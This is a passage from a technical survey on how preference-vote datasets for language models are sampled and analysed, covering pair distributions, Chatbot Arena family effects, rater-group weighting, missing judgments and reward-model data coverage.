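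Their remedy represents each response as a point in space and weights it by the share of the space that lies closer to it than to any other response in the dataset. Training then multiplies each comparison's term by the weights of both responses. For example, if the space is a square with sides of length 1 and the responses are at three of its corners, (0,0), (1,0) and (1,1), their weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a response at (0.9,1), a near-duplicate of the one at (1,1), changes the weights as follows.

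| Response | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0.375 | 0.340 |
| (1,0) | 0.250 | 0.240 |
| (1,1) | 0.375 | 0.025 |
| (0.9,1), the near-duplicate | – | 0.395 |

The two similar responses now have a combined weight of 0.42, compared with 0.375 for the original alone. The weight is divided very unequally between them, but this hardly matters because raters make almost the same choices whichever of the two is the opponent. The weighted method ranks responses by their win rate against opponents drawn in proportion to these weights, which amounts to choosing a new pair distribution.

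That distribution depends on how the analyst measures similarity and which space of possible responses they choose. In the example with A, B and C, rewordings of C would share its weight, so adding them would barely affect the result. But the winner would change from A to B if the share of the space closest to C rose from 15% to 25%. Two analysts who represent text differently could therefore get different winners from the same votes. The proof also assumes that raters value nearby responses almost equally, which could easily be false for two medical answers that differ only in the dose.

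Procaccia and colleagues tested the weighted method on descriptions of Paris written by OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. The same model simulated raters who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Standard training gave descriptions about romance the highest average score, but after the researchers added near-duplicates, descriptions about art scored highest. The weighted method's scores stayed roughly the same. The researchers designed this example to expose the problem and do not estimate how often near-duplicates cause it in real datasets.

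The theory also requires enough votes on every pair, but in most preference datasets each response appears in only one comparison. Procaccia and colleagues suggest first grouping similar responses and treating each group as one output. This would give more votes per pair, but the results would depend on how the analyst formed the groups.

### When the two outputs in a pair depend on each other

The proof that training follows Borda scores assumes that every output faces the same mix of opponents. Organisers often break this condition, for instance by comparing each output mostly with others of similar rank. Gölz and colleagues show that standard training can then favour an output with almost no value to anyone, even though raters value another output much more.

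Their construction has three equal groups of raters, who all value the first output at 1/3. To create each new output, they find the group that values the latest output most and cut its utility to zero. Each of the other two groups gains slightly less than half of what that group lost. If Δ is the loss multiplied by β, each gain is

(Δ/2 − log(1 + tanh(Δ/4)³)) / β.

Average utility falls at each step, because the two gains add up to less than the loss. But the new output still wins a majority of votes against the previous one. Because the choice curve is S-shaped, one large loss costs fewer votes than two moderate gains bring in. With β = 5, the first five outputs are:

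| Output | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Average utility | Votes won against the previous output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.333 | – |
| 2 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.325 | 50.9% |
| 3 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.305 | 52.3% |
| 4 | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.265 | 55.0% |
| 5 | 0 | 0.51 | 0.22 | 0.244 | 52.5% |

Suppose the organiser compares almost only neighbouring outputs in this sequence. Each output beats the one before it, so the fitted scores rise from the first output to the last. A developer who trains a language model hard toward high scores will get a model that produces the last output, which has the lowest average utility. As the sequence gets longer, that utility approaches zero, so the distortion has no upper limit.

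A few direct votes between distant outputs would reveal the problem. The fitted scores predict that the fifth output beats the first 61% of the time, but raters would choose it only 41% of the time. But standard training gives direct votes very little influence when they are rare.

Large losses require an extreme version of this plan. Average utility takes about ten steps to halve and more than 200 outputs to fall to a tenth of its starting value. Real outputs seem unlikely to line up like this, but milder versions are plausible, and Gölz and colleagues are concerned about Chatbot Arena because it samples new and highly ranked models more often than others.

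### Related models in the arena

Real votes give some idea of how badly a single score per output fails in practice. Choice theorists have long expected it to fail when two options are nearly alike. Someone comparing two recordings of the same piece of music will focus on their few differences, so the better recording may win more often than its general popularity suggests. Language models also come in families whose members are nearly alike.

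Bakshi and colleagues looked for this effect in 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes from April 2023 to August 2024. They used public names and documentation to label each pair of models as two versions of one model, two sizes from one generation, two other models from one company, or unrelated. They then fitted the equation

log-odds that A beats B = k × (s(A) − s(B)),

with the multiplier k set to 1 for unrelated pairs and estimated for each kind of related pair. A multiplier above 1 means that votes are more lopsided than the models' scores imply. The main analysis dropped ties and used pairs with at least 50 decisive votes. The last two columns of the table show how the multipliers changed when the researchers counted each tie as half a win and when they used the smaller 2025 data release.

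| Kind of pair | Number of pairs | Multiplier | 95% interval | Ties as half-wins | 2025 release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 17 | 1.37 | 1.20 to 1.76 | 1.19 | 1.24 |
| Sizes from one generation | 49 | 1.26 | 1.14 to 1.34 | 1.10 | 1.15 |
| Other models from one company | 119 | 1.12 | 1.01 to 1.19 | 1.06 | 1.17 |

A multiplier of 1.37 raises a predicted win rate of 55% to 57%, and 70% to 76%. For the two Llama 3 models, the predicted 60.3% and the actual 64.7% correspond to a multiplier of about 1.45. The gap between prediction and result is larger for some pairs. For example, a preview version of 01.AI's Yi-Large had a predicted 55% chance of beating the final version, but the preview won 65% of their 229 decisive votes.

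Timing does not seem to explain the result, although the arena samples new models heavily after launch and its voters change over time. The multipliers hardly changed when Bakshi and colleagues gave every model a separate score for each week (1.36, 1.23 and 1.13), and unrelated models that launched within two weeks of each other had a multiplier of 0.99. The effect also persisted when they looked only at English prompts, separated coding prompts from others, or adjusted for the mix of prompts.

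The size of the effect is less certain. The figure for versions comes from few pairs and depends heavily on how the analyst treats ties, which are more common between related models. In the 2025 data, the three multipliers together differ clearly from 1, but each is uncertain on its own. The cause is also unclear, because arena data can't separate two explanations. Voters may focus on small differences, which would fit the finding that votes tend to be more decisive when two models word their answers similarly. Voters may also vary in their taste for features that related models share.

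The correction barely affects the leaderboard. The rank correlation between the corrected and ordinary scores is 0.9999, no model moves by more than 8 points on the arena's scale, and no two related models swap places. About 89% of the votes compare unrelated models, so they largely determine the order. The predicted odds between related models are less reliable. In 2024 votes that the researchers kept out of the fit, these odds were about 9% too close to even on the log scale.

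This suggests that the predicted order is more reliable than the predicted odds for pairs that nobody has compared. Scores probably predict the result reasonably well when many well-mixed comparisons link two unrelated models. The prediction is more doubtful for two versions of the same model, and especially for outputs linked only through a long series of close contests. Standard errors don't reflect this problem because they are calculated as if the statistical model were correct.

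### Deciding which comparisons should count

An organiser can avoid an accidental pair distribution by stating the intended one before collecting votes. Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026) take this approach in *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*. They define the quantity they want directly from the true win rates, then estimate it from the available votes. One example is an output's average win rate when every other output counts equally as an opponent.

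The right mix of opponents depends on how the scores will be used. Someone choosing between a few products may care only about comparisons among those products. A developer training a language model probably needs opponents that resemble what the model writes, since the harmful example with 99% C depended on a large mismatch between the opponents and the model's writing. Giving every opponent equal weight is easy to explain, but near-duplicates can then skew the result.

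If the votes came from a distribution other than the target, as with adaptive sampling, the analyst can reweight them. Each vote's weight is the target probability of its pair divided by the pair's sampling probability. Suppose the organiser in the three-output example collected 800 votes on A against B, 100 on A against C and 100 on B against C. Training on the unweighted votes would put A first. If all pairs should count equally, each vote between A and B gets a weight of (1/3)/0.8, or 0.42, and every other vote gets (1/3)/0.1, or 3.3. B then comes first, with an average win rate of 70% to A's 60%.

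Weighting makes the result less precise, because it relies heavily on the 200 votes involving C. If the three pairs were equally noisy, these 1,000 votes would give only as much precision as about 420 votes spread evenly across the pairs. Analysts often cap the weights so that votes on rarely sampled pairs don't dominate, but this brings back some of the bias. Weighting can't help if a pair had no chance of selection.

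Frauen and colleagues reduce the noise with a prediction model. They use it to estimate the win rate for every prompt and pair, then use weighted votes only to correct its errors. In simulations with 1,000 prompts, the corrected method's 95% intervals contained the true average win rates 94% of the time. Intervals from the predictions alone did so 17% of the time, because they did not account for the model's bias.

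This correction assumes that once the analyst accounts for the recorded prompt details, the chance of seeing a vote doesn't depend on what the vote would have been. The assumption fails when a visitor picks two models because they already expect one to win, or leaves without voting because both answers are poor. Weighting by pair also doesn't correct for an unrepresentative pool of raters.

An organiser who controls the sampling can set each pair's chance of being compared to suit the scores they want to estimate. Frauen and colleagues derive a rule that favours pairs whose votes vary most and affect those scores most. The rule samples expensive pairs less often, so a pair that costs four times as much as an otherwise similar one gets about half the probability. In a simulation with equal costs, the rule reduced the average squared error in Borda scores by only about 8% compared with random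 sampling, and the difference was within the margin of error. Random sampling may therefore be good enough when all pairs cost the same.

### Comparing important pairs directly

When a decision depends on one pair, it is safest to collect votes on that pair. Bakshi and colleagues simulated a company testing whether a new model beats its predecessor, using the multipliers they had estimated. With 3,000 votes against unrelated models, the typical error in the predicted win rate was 2.7 percentage points, nearly all of it bias that more votes would not remove. With 3,000 direct votes, the error was 0.9 points. About 260 direct votes were enough to limit the error to 3 points.

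The organiser should report the direct result separately, since a fit with one score per output would blend it with votes on other pairs. Direct testing only makes sense for the comparisons that matter most, because at 260 votes per pair, covering all 8,256 pairs of the 129 models in the 2024 log would take more than two million votes.

### Maximal lotteries

Another remedy replaces the single score with a maximal lottery, a set of probabilities for choosing among the outputs. For each pair of outputs, the analyst calculates a margin, which is the share of raters who prefer the first output minus the share who prefer the second. The analyst then chooses the probabilities so that the lottery's average margin against every output is at least zero, which means no output or mix of outputs beats it on average.

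If one output beats all the others, the lottery always chooses it. In the three-output example it chooses A, however often the organiser sampled C. When majorities form a cycle, the lottery chooses among several outputs at random. Suppose A beats B by 60 to 40, B beats C by 70 to 30, and C beats A by 80 to 20. The lottery chooses A a third of the time, B half the time and C a sixth of the time. Against A, for instance, the expected loss from choosing B, 0.5 × 0.2, equals the expected gain from choosing C, 1/6 × 0.6.

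How often the organiser samples a pair affects only how precisely they know its margin. Nash learning applies the same idea to training a language model, so its distortion guarantee holds under any pair distribution that gives every pair some chance of selection. For β = 5, distortion is at most 2.53, even for the sequence of outputs on which standard training has unbounded distortion.

The method needs a margin for every pair, but most real datasets lack votes on many pairs. An analyst who fills the gaps with Bradley-Terry predictions reintroduces the assumption that the lottery was meant to avoid. Exact duplicates do not affect the result, but Halpern and colleagues note that near-duplicates can affect it, no matter how similar they are.

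An ordinary sampling error could also move all of the probability from one output to another, because an output gets all of it even if it beats every rival by only 51 to 49. A lottery doesn't produce a full ranking, so an arena would still need a way to order the models that receive no probability. In the three-output example, the lottery always chooses an answer that 40% of raters like least, which an organiser looking for broad acceptance would not want.

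## Which raters should judge which outputs

Even when the pairs are well chosen, scores can be misleading if different kinds of people judge different outputs. Suppose the public consists of two groups of equal size and, to keep the arithmetic simple, that each rater approves or disapproves of one output at a time instead of comparing two.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Whole public |
|---|---|---|---|
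| Approve X | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| Approve Y | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Suppose two equally large groups rate X and Y. Group 1 approves of X 90% of the time and group 2 approves of it 30% of the time, while both approve of Y 60% of the time. X and Y are then tied at 60% overall. But if 80% of X's ratings come from group 1, X's measured approval is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30%, or 78%, so X appears to lead by 18 points even though every rater answered honestly.

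An analyst who knows each rater's group can correct this by averaging within each group and then weighting the groups equally, which brings X back to 60%. This is the same as giving each of group 1's ratings of X a weight of 0.5/0.8, or 0.625, and each of group 2's a weight of 0.5/0.2, or 2.5. The corrected score is still less precise than it would be if each group had supplied half the ratings. With 1,000 ratings of X, its typical error is 1.7 points instead of 1.2.

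No weights can repair the estimate if group 2 never saw X. The analyst has only group 1's 90%, and the true overall figure could be anything from 45% to 95%. Since the groups agree about Y, the analyst might assume they also agree about X and report 90%, which would be a larger error than the original one.

### Three kinds of missing judgment

Statisticians classify missing data by what determines the chance that a value is missing. *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (Marlin, Zemel and colleagues, 2012) applies Little and Rubin's standard definitions to a table of people's ratings.

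| Kind | What the chance of a missing judgment depends on | Example in preference data |
|---|---|---|
| Missing completely at random | Nothing related to opinions | A lottery decides which raters see each output |
| Missing at random | Only information the organiser has | The organiser sends French answers to French speakers and records each rater's language |
| Missing not at random | The missing opinion itself, even given that information | Raters skip answers they dislike |

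Let x be the complete table of opinions, x(obs) the opinions the organiser has observed together with recorded facts about the raters, such as their language, and r the pattern of filled and empty cells. Judgments are missing completely at random if P(r | x) = P(r), missing at random if P(r | x) = P(r | x(obs)), and missing not at random otherwise.

Ratings are "missing at random" if, among raters with the same recorded information, the unseen opinions had no influence on who judged what. The name is confusing because the assignment can be deliberate, as when an organiser routes medical answers to doctors. When ratings are missing at random, the analyst can ignore the cause of the gaps as long as the analysis uses the recorded information. In the example, X's ratings are missing at random if the organiser recorded each rater's group and missing not at random otherwise, even though the raters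 and their answers are the same in both cases.

The bias from skipping is harder to correct. Suppose that in each group, 60 of every 100 people approve of Y and 40 disapprove. If everyone who approves rates Y but half of those who disapprove skip it, the data contain 60 approvals for every 20 disapprovals, and Y's approval appears to be 75% instead of 60%. Weighting the groups equally doesn't help, because approval is inflated to 75% in both.

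Marlin and colleagues found strong evidence of this kind of selection on LaunchCast, Yahoo's online radio service. They surveyed 5,400 users in 2006, and 65% said their opinion of a song affected whether they rated it. About 94% said they very often rated songs they loved, and 78% said the same about songs they hated, but only 37% said it about songs they felt neutral about.

The researchers then asked the same users to rate ten songs chosen at random from a list of 1,000. Four- and five-star ratings were many times rarer for these songs than among the ratings users had chosen to give. This was partly because users could steer their stations toward music they liked, so they rarely heard songs they would have rated badly. The survey itself probably didn't make people harsher, since the two ratings agreed well in about 1,700 cases where someone had rated the same song both ways.

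Preference data may well have a similar bias wherever raters can skip questions, drop out or choose what they see. Paid raters who must answer every question have fewer chances to skip, but they can still drop out.

### Randomize within groups

The simplest protection is to assign outputs to raters at random. PRISM, a dataset of conversations with 21 language models, mostly does this. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (*The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, 2024) asked each participant to hold six conversations on topics of their choice. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a sliding scale. The average participant rated 14 of the 21 models, and Kirk and colleagues treat the ratings for the other models as missing at random.

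There are two exceptions. The interface dropped any model that failed or took more than 30 seconds to answer, which would inflate the ratings of a model that tended to fail on difficult questions. After the opening message, the conversation continued only with the model the participant had rated highest, so a model's later ratings all came from people who already liked it. Kirk and colleagues avoid this second problem by ranking models on opening messages alone.

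Random assignment makes the comparison between outputs fair, but only for the raters in the pool. If group 1 makes up 80% of the pool, random assignment still gives X 78% approval and Y 60% on average. It can also give an output an uneven mix of groups by chance when each output has few raters. With 20 random raters per output from an evenly divided pool, X's approval has a typical error of 11 points. Drawing ten raters at random from each group instead, which is called stratifying, reduces the error to 8.7 points. Without stratifying, the same improvement would take 60% more raters.

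For the HUMAINE leaderboard, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain to compare 28 models. To stratify the raters, they defined 22 groups by age, ethnicity and political affiliation within each country, and ran a separate tournament for each. In each tournament, they selected the pairs of models whose outcome was most uncertain. They collected between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons per tournament, an average of five to seven per pair.

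Age affected the rankings most. A model's rank among people of a given age differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those 55 and over, and in Britain it came second and tenth among the same age groups. A leaderboard with mostly young voters would therefore overrate it for the public as a whole. But the participants chose their own topics, so some of the difference may reflect what each age group talks about.

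An organiser can't balance every combination of characteristics. Crossing HUMAINE's categories for age, ethnicity and politics would create 96 groups instead of 22, and many would be tiny. Petrova and colleagues therefore let one person take part in several tournaments, so a Hispanic Democrat under 35 could join three. Their analysis pools all the comparisons and gives each AI model an overall score plus a separate adjustment for each characteristic of the rater. The statistical model adds these adjustments together, so it would miss a preference that only young Republicans share.

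### Give different groups some of the same outputs

Balanced groups of raters aren't enough if each group judges different material. Suppose teachers approve 80% of the lesson plans they judge and programmers approve 50% of the code they judge. The gap may arise because the lesson plans are better or because the programmers are stricter. If both groups also judge a common set of outputs, and the teachers' approval rate on that set is 15 points higher, then about half of the 30-point gap comes from strictness. This assumes that the difference in strictness is the same for all kinds of output, so the common set should resemble the rest.

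PRISM has no planned common set, because participants wrote all their own messages. Their topics differed by group. Older people, for example, asked more about elections and travel than younger people, and women and non-binary people discussed gender more than men did. Rankings also changed with the topic. Zephyr-7B did well in conversations about controversial subjects but not in unguided ones, and the reverse was true of Claude 2. When a model ranks lower in one region than another, as Llama 7B did among participants in Asia, it's hard to tell whether people there have different tastes or asked different questions.

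Some PRISM participants happened to ask the same question. In one cluster of messages that Kirk and colleagues found, seven religious and seven non-religious people asked whether God exists. People preferred different answers even within clusters of equivalent messages, so topic choice does not fully explain the differences in PRISM. However, these accidental overlaps are too small for ranking 21 models.

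Community Alignment deliberately creates overlap between raters. Zhang and colleagues first gave raters prompts from a prepared list, each with a fixed set of four responses, to show how people differ when they judge the same thing. They then asked raters to write their own prompts, which show what people actually ask. Professional translators put the list's 1,146 English prompts into the other languages. Raters worked in their native language, except in India, where they used Hindi or English, whichever they knew better.

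A common set of responses reveals differences between raters only if the responses differ. Zhang and colleagues found that when a language model independently writes four responses to an everyday prompt, at least one expresses traditional values only 15% of the time, so a rater who wants such a response usually cannot express that preference. Asking the model to write four responses that represent diverse values raised the figure to 60%. Community Alignment uses this technique.

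| | PRISM | Community Alignment | HUMAINE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the prompts | Raters | Organisers first, then raters | Raters |
| What a rater compares at first | Up to four of 21 models | Four responses written by one model | Two of 28 models |
| How the organisers balance raters | Samples matched to the census in two countries, regional quotas elsewhere | Recruitment targets in five countries, then balanced subsets | 22 groups, each with its own tournament |
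| Planned common set across groups | None | The prepared prompts | The models, but not the prompts |

Even careful recruitment can leave gaps. Zhang and colleagues wanted their raters to match the people who use generative AI in each country. Many people over 55 struggled with the rating software and needed help by video call, and 69% of the Indian raters were men. The instructions were in English, so every rater had to know some English. The researchers recruited again from underrepresented groups, then selected 2,215 of the 3,603 raters to form subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. They couldn't balance education, and 48% of raters in the French subset had at least some graduate education.

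### Judgments from different periods

The outputs a rater can judge also depend on when the rater votes. A model released in August 2024 can't receive votes from 2023, so the raters of 2023 are in effect a group that never saw its outputs. This matters if raters' standards change over time.

Chen and colleagues studied the rise in "both are bad" votes on Chatbot Arena in a way meant to separate changes in voters from changes in models. They used 1.26 million votes on 2,231 pairs of models that should not have changed, because each model either was sold as a fixed version or had public weights. They compared each pair only with itself at other times. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in both mid-2023 and 2024. The share of "both are bad" votes rose in all fourteen, from 15.5% to 23.3% on average.

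The voters themselves seem to have changed. When the same voter judged the same pair more than a month apart, the share rose by 2.30 percentage points a month. Among people's first recorded votes, it rose by 1.25 points a month. The overall trend of 1.71 points a month fell only to 1.57 when the researchers adjusted for the language, content, difficulty and length of prompts. It also persisted during periods when the site's interface didn't change. The study doesn't establish whether voters wanted better answers or had become better at noticing flaws.

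This trend did not show in the site's overall figures. Voters rejected both answers in 19.4% of all votes in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024, because the models had improved about as fast as the voters' standards had risen. But among 18 unchanged models with many votes, 17 had a significant rise in rejections, so a company that followed one of those 17 would have seen it appear to get worse.

The remedy is to have raters judge a common set of outputs in every period. Suppose voters reject both answers from one pair of models 15% of the time in January, and both answers from a newer pair 24% of the time in August. If rejections of unchanged reference pairs rose by 13 points over those months, the newer pair's rate would be about 11% by January's standard, which is better than the older pair's. Chen and colleagues tested this kind of correction on the 18 models, using only pairs that didn't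 include the model being corrected. The average upward trend fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

Votes for one answer over the other are safer to compare across periods than labels such as "acceptable", since the stronger model's share of those votes was flat in 2024. That share had fallen by up to 9.4 points during 2023, although few people were voting then, and on a small set of models. A developer who combines "acceptable" labels from 2023 and 2024 mixes two standards, and a reward model trained on them may learn to overrate older responses. Chen and colleagues suggest asking raters both which answer they prefer and whether each is acceptable, so that a change in standards affects only the second question. They also point out that if people's needs really have risen, a measure of current satisfaction should reflect that. A site could publish both the raw and the corrected figures.

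Working conditions could shift judgments over shorter periods. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that raters under prolonged stress may come to prefer different responses. If many raters worked under the same conditions, their preferences could change in the same direction, and averaging wouldn't cancel the change. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have not yet tested this hypothesis, but an organiser can easily guard against the effect by spreading each output's ratings over different work shifts and teams.

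### Record what each rater saw

An analyst needs records of how the organiser assigned tasks to raters to correct for uneven assignment. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that the preference datasets available to researchers often lack detailed logs of this. Besides the code that links each rater's answers, the organiser should keep the rater's relevant group information, the time of each judgment, and every output shown, including those the rater skipped.

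If skips are recorded, the organiser can check how the skippers would have rated the output. In the earlier example, 1,000 people see Y, of whom 600 approve, 200 disapprove and 200 skip. Suppose the organiser pays a random 50 of the skippers to answer and all of them disapprove. The analyst can then estimate that the other 150 would disapprove too, which corrects Y's approval from 75% to 60%. A button that lets raters give a reason for skipping would also help to distinguish those who don't understand a medical answer from those who dislike it.

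The organiser should also record the probability that each rater would see each output. If each member of group 1 had an 80% chance of seeing X and each member of group 2 had a 20% chance, the analyst can weight each rating by one divided by its probability (1.25 for group 1 and 5 for group 2). This corrects the bias even if nobody recorded the groups. Weighting by pair probability uses the same principle.

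Removing raters for poor work also creates missing judgments. Zhang and colleagues removed more than 350 people who failed quality checks, while HUMAINE removed less than 1.6% of its participants. Such removals can change majority verdicts, as Ghafouri and colleagues found with inconsistent raters. Keeping the removed ratings in a separate file would let an analyst check whether removing them changed the result.

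### Weight the groups

Once the records exist, the analyst can weight each group by its share of the population that the scores should represent. Petrova and colleagues do this with census data. Weighting keeps everyone's answers, which is an advantage over selecting a balanced subset, as Zhang and colleagues did. But if a group has very few raters for its share of the population, each of them gets a large weight, and a handful of people can determine the result.

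Weighting assumes that the members of a group who judged an output resemble those who didn't. This may be false even when the sample looks balanced. If the only people over 55 in a dataset are those comfortable with the rating software, giving them more weight won't reveal what other older people think. The groups must also differ in their opinions, so weighting by ethnicity does little if opinions mainly differ by age.

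A weighted average can also hide harm to a minority. Kirk and colleagues simulated panels of 100 American participants, with each panel choosing one model for everyone by average rating. Compared with representative panels, all-white panels tended to choose models that the whole sample rated higher but non-white participants rated lower. The samples were small, so this may not hold more widely, but it is a good reason to publish each group's results alongside the average.

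### Fill gaps with matrix factorization

Instead of weighting the ratings they have, analysts can predict the ones they lack. A common method is matrix factorization, which recommendation systems use to guess what people will like. It gives each rater i a short list of numbers u(i) and each output j a list v(j) of the same length. The predicted rating is the sum of the products of the matching numbers, written u(i)·v(j). A computer chooses the lists that minimise

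Σ (x(i,j) − u(i)·v(j))² + λ × (Σ |u(i)|² + Σ |v(j)|²).

The first sum covers only the ratings that exist. The second part penalises large numbers so that the method doesn't fit chance patterns too closely, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

For example, let +1 mean approval and −1 disapproval. One rater approves of A and B and disapproves of C and D. Another disapproves of A and B, approves of C and hasn't seen D. If we ignore the penalty, one number per output and one per rater are enough to fit these ratings: 1 for A and B, −1 for C and D, 1 for the first rater and −1 for the second. The second rater's predicted rating of D is then (−1) × (−1) = 1, or approval. This is a reasonable guess if the outputs differ mainly in one respect, such as formality. It's wrong if the second rater likes C for its humour and D has none.

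The method can show agreement that doesn't exist. The penalty pulls the numbers representing a rater with few ratings toward zero. Many versions also add each output's average rating to the prediction, so that rater appears to share the average opinion. Most raters in a sparse table have few ratings, so the completed table can hide divisions in the public.

Groups can also appear to agree when one of them never judged an output. If group 2 never saw X, every rating of X comes from group 1, and both groups approve of Y equally, so the ratings don't reveal any difference between them. Matrix factorization would predict that about 90% of group 2 approves of X, when the true figure is 30%. Ratings of other outputs might show that the groups' tastes differ, but they wouldn't show how those tastes apply to X.

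Analysts usually test predictions by hiding some of the known ratings, predicting them from the rest and measuring the error. This test would not detect the mistake here, because the hidden ratings of X would also come from group 1 and the predictions would look very accurate. Marlin and colleagues instead trained their methods on songs that users had chosen to rate and tested them on the randomly chosen songs. Predictions improved significantly when the method also modelled how the chance of rating a song depended on the user's opinion of it. Such a model is an assumption, which the researchers could check only because they had collected the random ratings.

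Tables with the missing ratings filled in are most useful as a check on other methods. Kirk and colleagues repeated their panel experiment after filling in the unseen ratings with a related technique and got similar results. This is fairly reassuring for PRISM, where chance caused most of the gaps. Halpern, Kehne and colleagues used matrix factorization only to prepare their Polis experiments. They think a method that chose comments from completed ballots would be unlikely to guarantee fair representation in the worst case.

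A few well-chosen ratings can give a more accurate estimate than a sophisticated prediction. If the organiser asked 50 random members of group 2 to judge X, about 15 would approve. Combining their ratings with group 1's would put X's overall approval at about 60%, with a typical error of just over 3 points, whereas the prediction from the completed table would be off by 30 points.

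## Coverage for training reward models

A reward model has to score responses that no rater has compared. It does this using features that responses share, such as length or tone. If raters chose the shorter answer for hundreds of questions, the reward model will probably favour a short answer to a new question. Raters therefore don't have to compare every pair of responses, but their comparisons need to cover the ways responses differ, including differences that become common only after training changes what the language model writes.

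### Measuring features instead of outputs

The simplest reward model is linear, like the model of raters' preferences described earlier. A response x with a list of d features φ(x) gets the score r(x) = w · φ(x). The features typically come from a language model with its last layer removed, and training finds the weights w. The Bradley-Terry prediction for A against B depends only on w · z, where z = φ(A) − φ(B) is the difference in their features.

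The information matrix adds up what all the comparisons reveal about the weights:

I = Σ p(1 − p) z zᵀ,

where p is the chance that A wins and z zᵀ is a table whose entry in row i and column j is the product of the i-th and j-th feature differences. With enough comparisons, the standard error of the score gap between any two responses is

√(vᵀ I⁻¹ v),

where v is the difference in their features. The formula applies even if no rater has seen either response.

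Zhu, Jordan and Jiao point out in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) that the comparison graph is the special case in which each response has its own private feature. The information matrix is then the matrix used to compute effective resistance, and a vote on one response gives no information about an unconnected one. The task is much easier when responses share features. Connecting 10,000 responses in a comparison graph takes at least 9,999 comparisons, however similar the responses are. Zhu and colleagues prove that with d shared features and n comparisons, the typical error on the kinds of difference found in the data shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), regardless of the number of responses.

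### A thousand comparisons, nearly all about length

Suppose a reward model has two features, length and accuracy, and a developer has 1,000 comparisons with nearly even votes. In 990 of them, the responses differ by one unit of length and are equally accurate. In the other ten, they differ by one unit of accuracy and are equally long. Each vote adds about 0.25 to the information on the weight of the feature that differs, so the totals are 247.5 for length and 2.5 for accuracy. The standard error is therefore 1/√247.5 ≈ 0.064 for the length weight and 1/√2.5 ≈ 0.63 for the accuracy weight. The table compares this dataset with two others of the same size.

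| Comparisons about length | Comparisons about accuracy | Standard error, length | Standard error, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 990 | 10 | 0.064 | 0.63 |
| 900 | 100 | 0.067 | 0.20 |
| 500 | 500 | 0.089 | 0.089 |

Moving 90 comparisons from length to accuracy makes the accuracy weight three times as precise and costs almost nothing in precision on length.

The original dataset could lead a developer to train a language model to be less accurate. Suppose raters choose the longer response 55% of the time and the more accurate one 55% of the time, so both true weights are 0.2. The estimated weight for length will almost certainly be positive. But there is a 26% chance that the more accurate response loses at least six of its ten comparisons, which gives accuracy a negative weight. There is also a 10% chance that it wins at least eight, which makes the estimated weight at least about seven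 times its true value.

Training shifts the language model furthest along the features with the largest estimated weights, and these are often the ones with the least data. If raters don't care about any of twenty features, and ten of them have 990 comparisons each while the other ten have ten each, the largest estimated weight will belong to one of the poorly measured features about 99% of the time. Training will then push hardest on a feature that raters don't care about. Testing the reward model on held-out comparisons from the length-and-accuracy dataset would barely reveal the problem, because 99% of those comparisons would also be about length.

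Features that always change together cause a worse problem. If every longer response in the data were also more accurate by the same amount, the votes would determine only the sum of the weights on length and accuracy. The reward model would have no sound basis for scoring a long answer full of errors, which a language model might learn to write if length earned a high score.

### Covering one good policy

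Theorists treat a language model as a policy, a rule that gives each response a probability. When a developer collects all the comparisons before training, the strongest coverage condition requires the data to be informative about whatever any policy might write. A much weaker condition requires the data to be informative only about what one good policy might write, and it guarantees that training will do about as well as that policy.

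Zhu and colleagues prove that the weaker condition is enough if the developer is pessimistic, meaning that they judge a policy by the lowest value its responses could plausibly have. For a single response, this amounts to a score of

w · v − c × √(vᵀ I⁻¹ v),

where v is now the difference between the response and a reference response, and c sets the degree of caution. The reference is necessary because comparisons reveal only differences. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature values in the data.

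In the example, suppose the estimated weights are 0.1 for length and 0.4 for accuracy. One response is three units longer than the reference and another is three units more accurate. Their ordinary scores are 0.3 and 1.2, so standard training favours the more accurate response. Their standard errors are 0.19 and 1.9. With c = 1, their pessimistic scores are 0.11 and −0.70, so pessimistic training favours the longer one.

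This caution can prevent serious mistakes. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four responses in which choosing the response with the highest ordinary score loses at least 0.1 in expected reward, no matter how many comparisons the dataset contains. The loss from the pessimistic choice shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of comparisons. A response that raters have hardly compared can get the top ordinary score by luck, however often they compare the others.

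But pessimism can't replace the missing comparisons. In the example, it produces a language model that writes longer answers, even though people may well want accuracy. The guarantee is weak in this case because the data don't cover the accurate policy, and a developer usually can't know in advance which policy is worth covering. One remedy, based on Zhu and colleagues' formula, is to collect more votes on the pair with the largest √(zᵀ I⁻¹ z), which here would be a pair that differs in accuracy.

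Later theory has mostly adopted the weaker condition. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that requiring coverage of all policies is often too restrictive in practice, and *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) studies preference data under single-policy coverage. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) allows the data to come from a policy other than the model about to be trained, provided that the data cover that starting model's relevant options.

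### Keeping the language model near its data

Exact pessimism is hard to apply to a neural network, so developers usually penalise the language model for moving away from its starting point. The penalty is based on the KL divergence, which is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the trained model's responses, where π(y) and π₀(y) are the probabilities that the trained and starting models give to response y.

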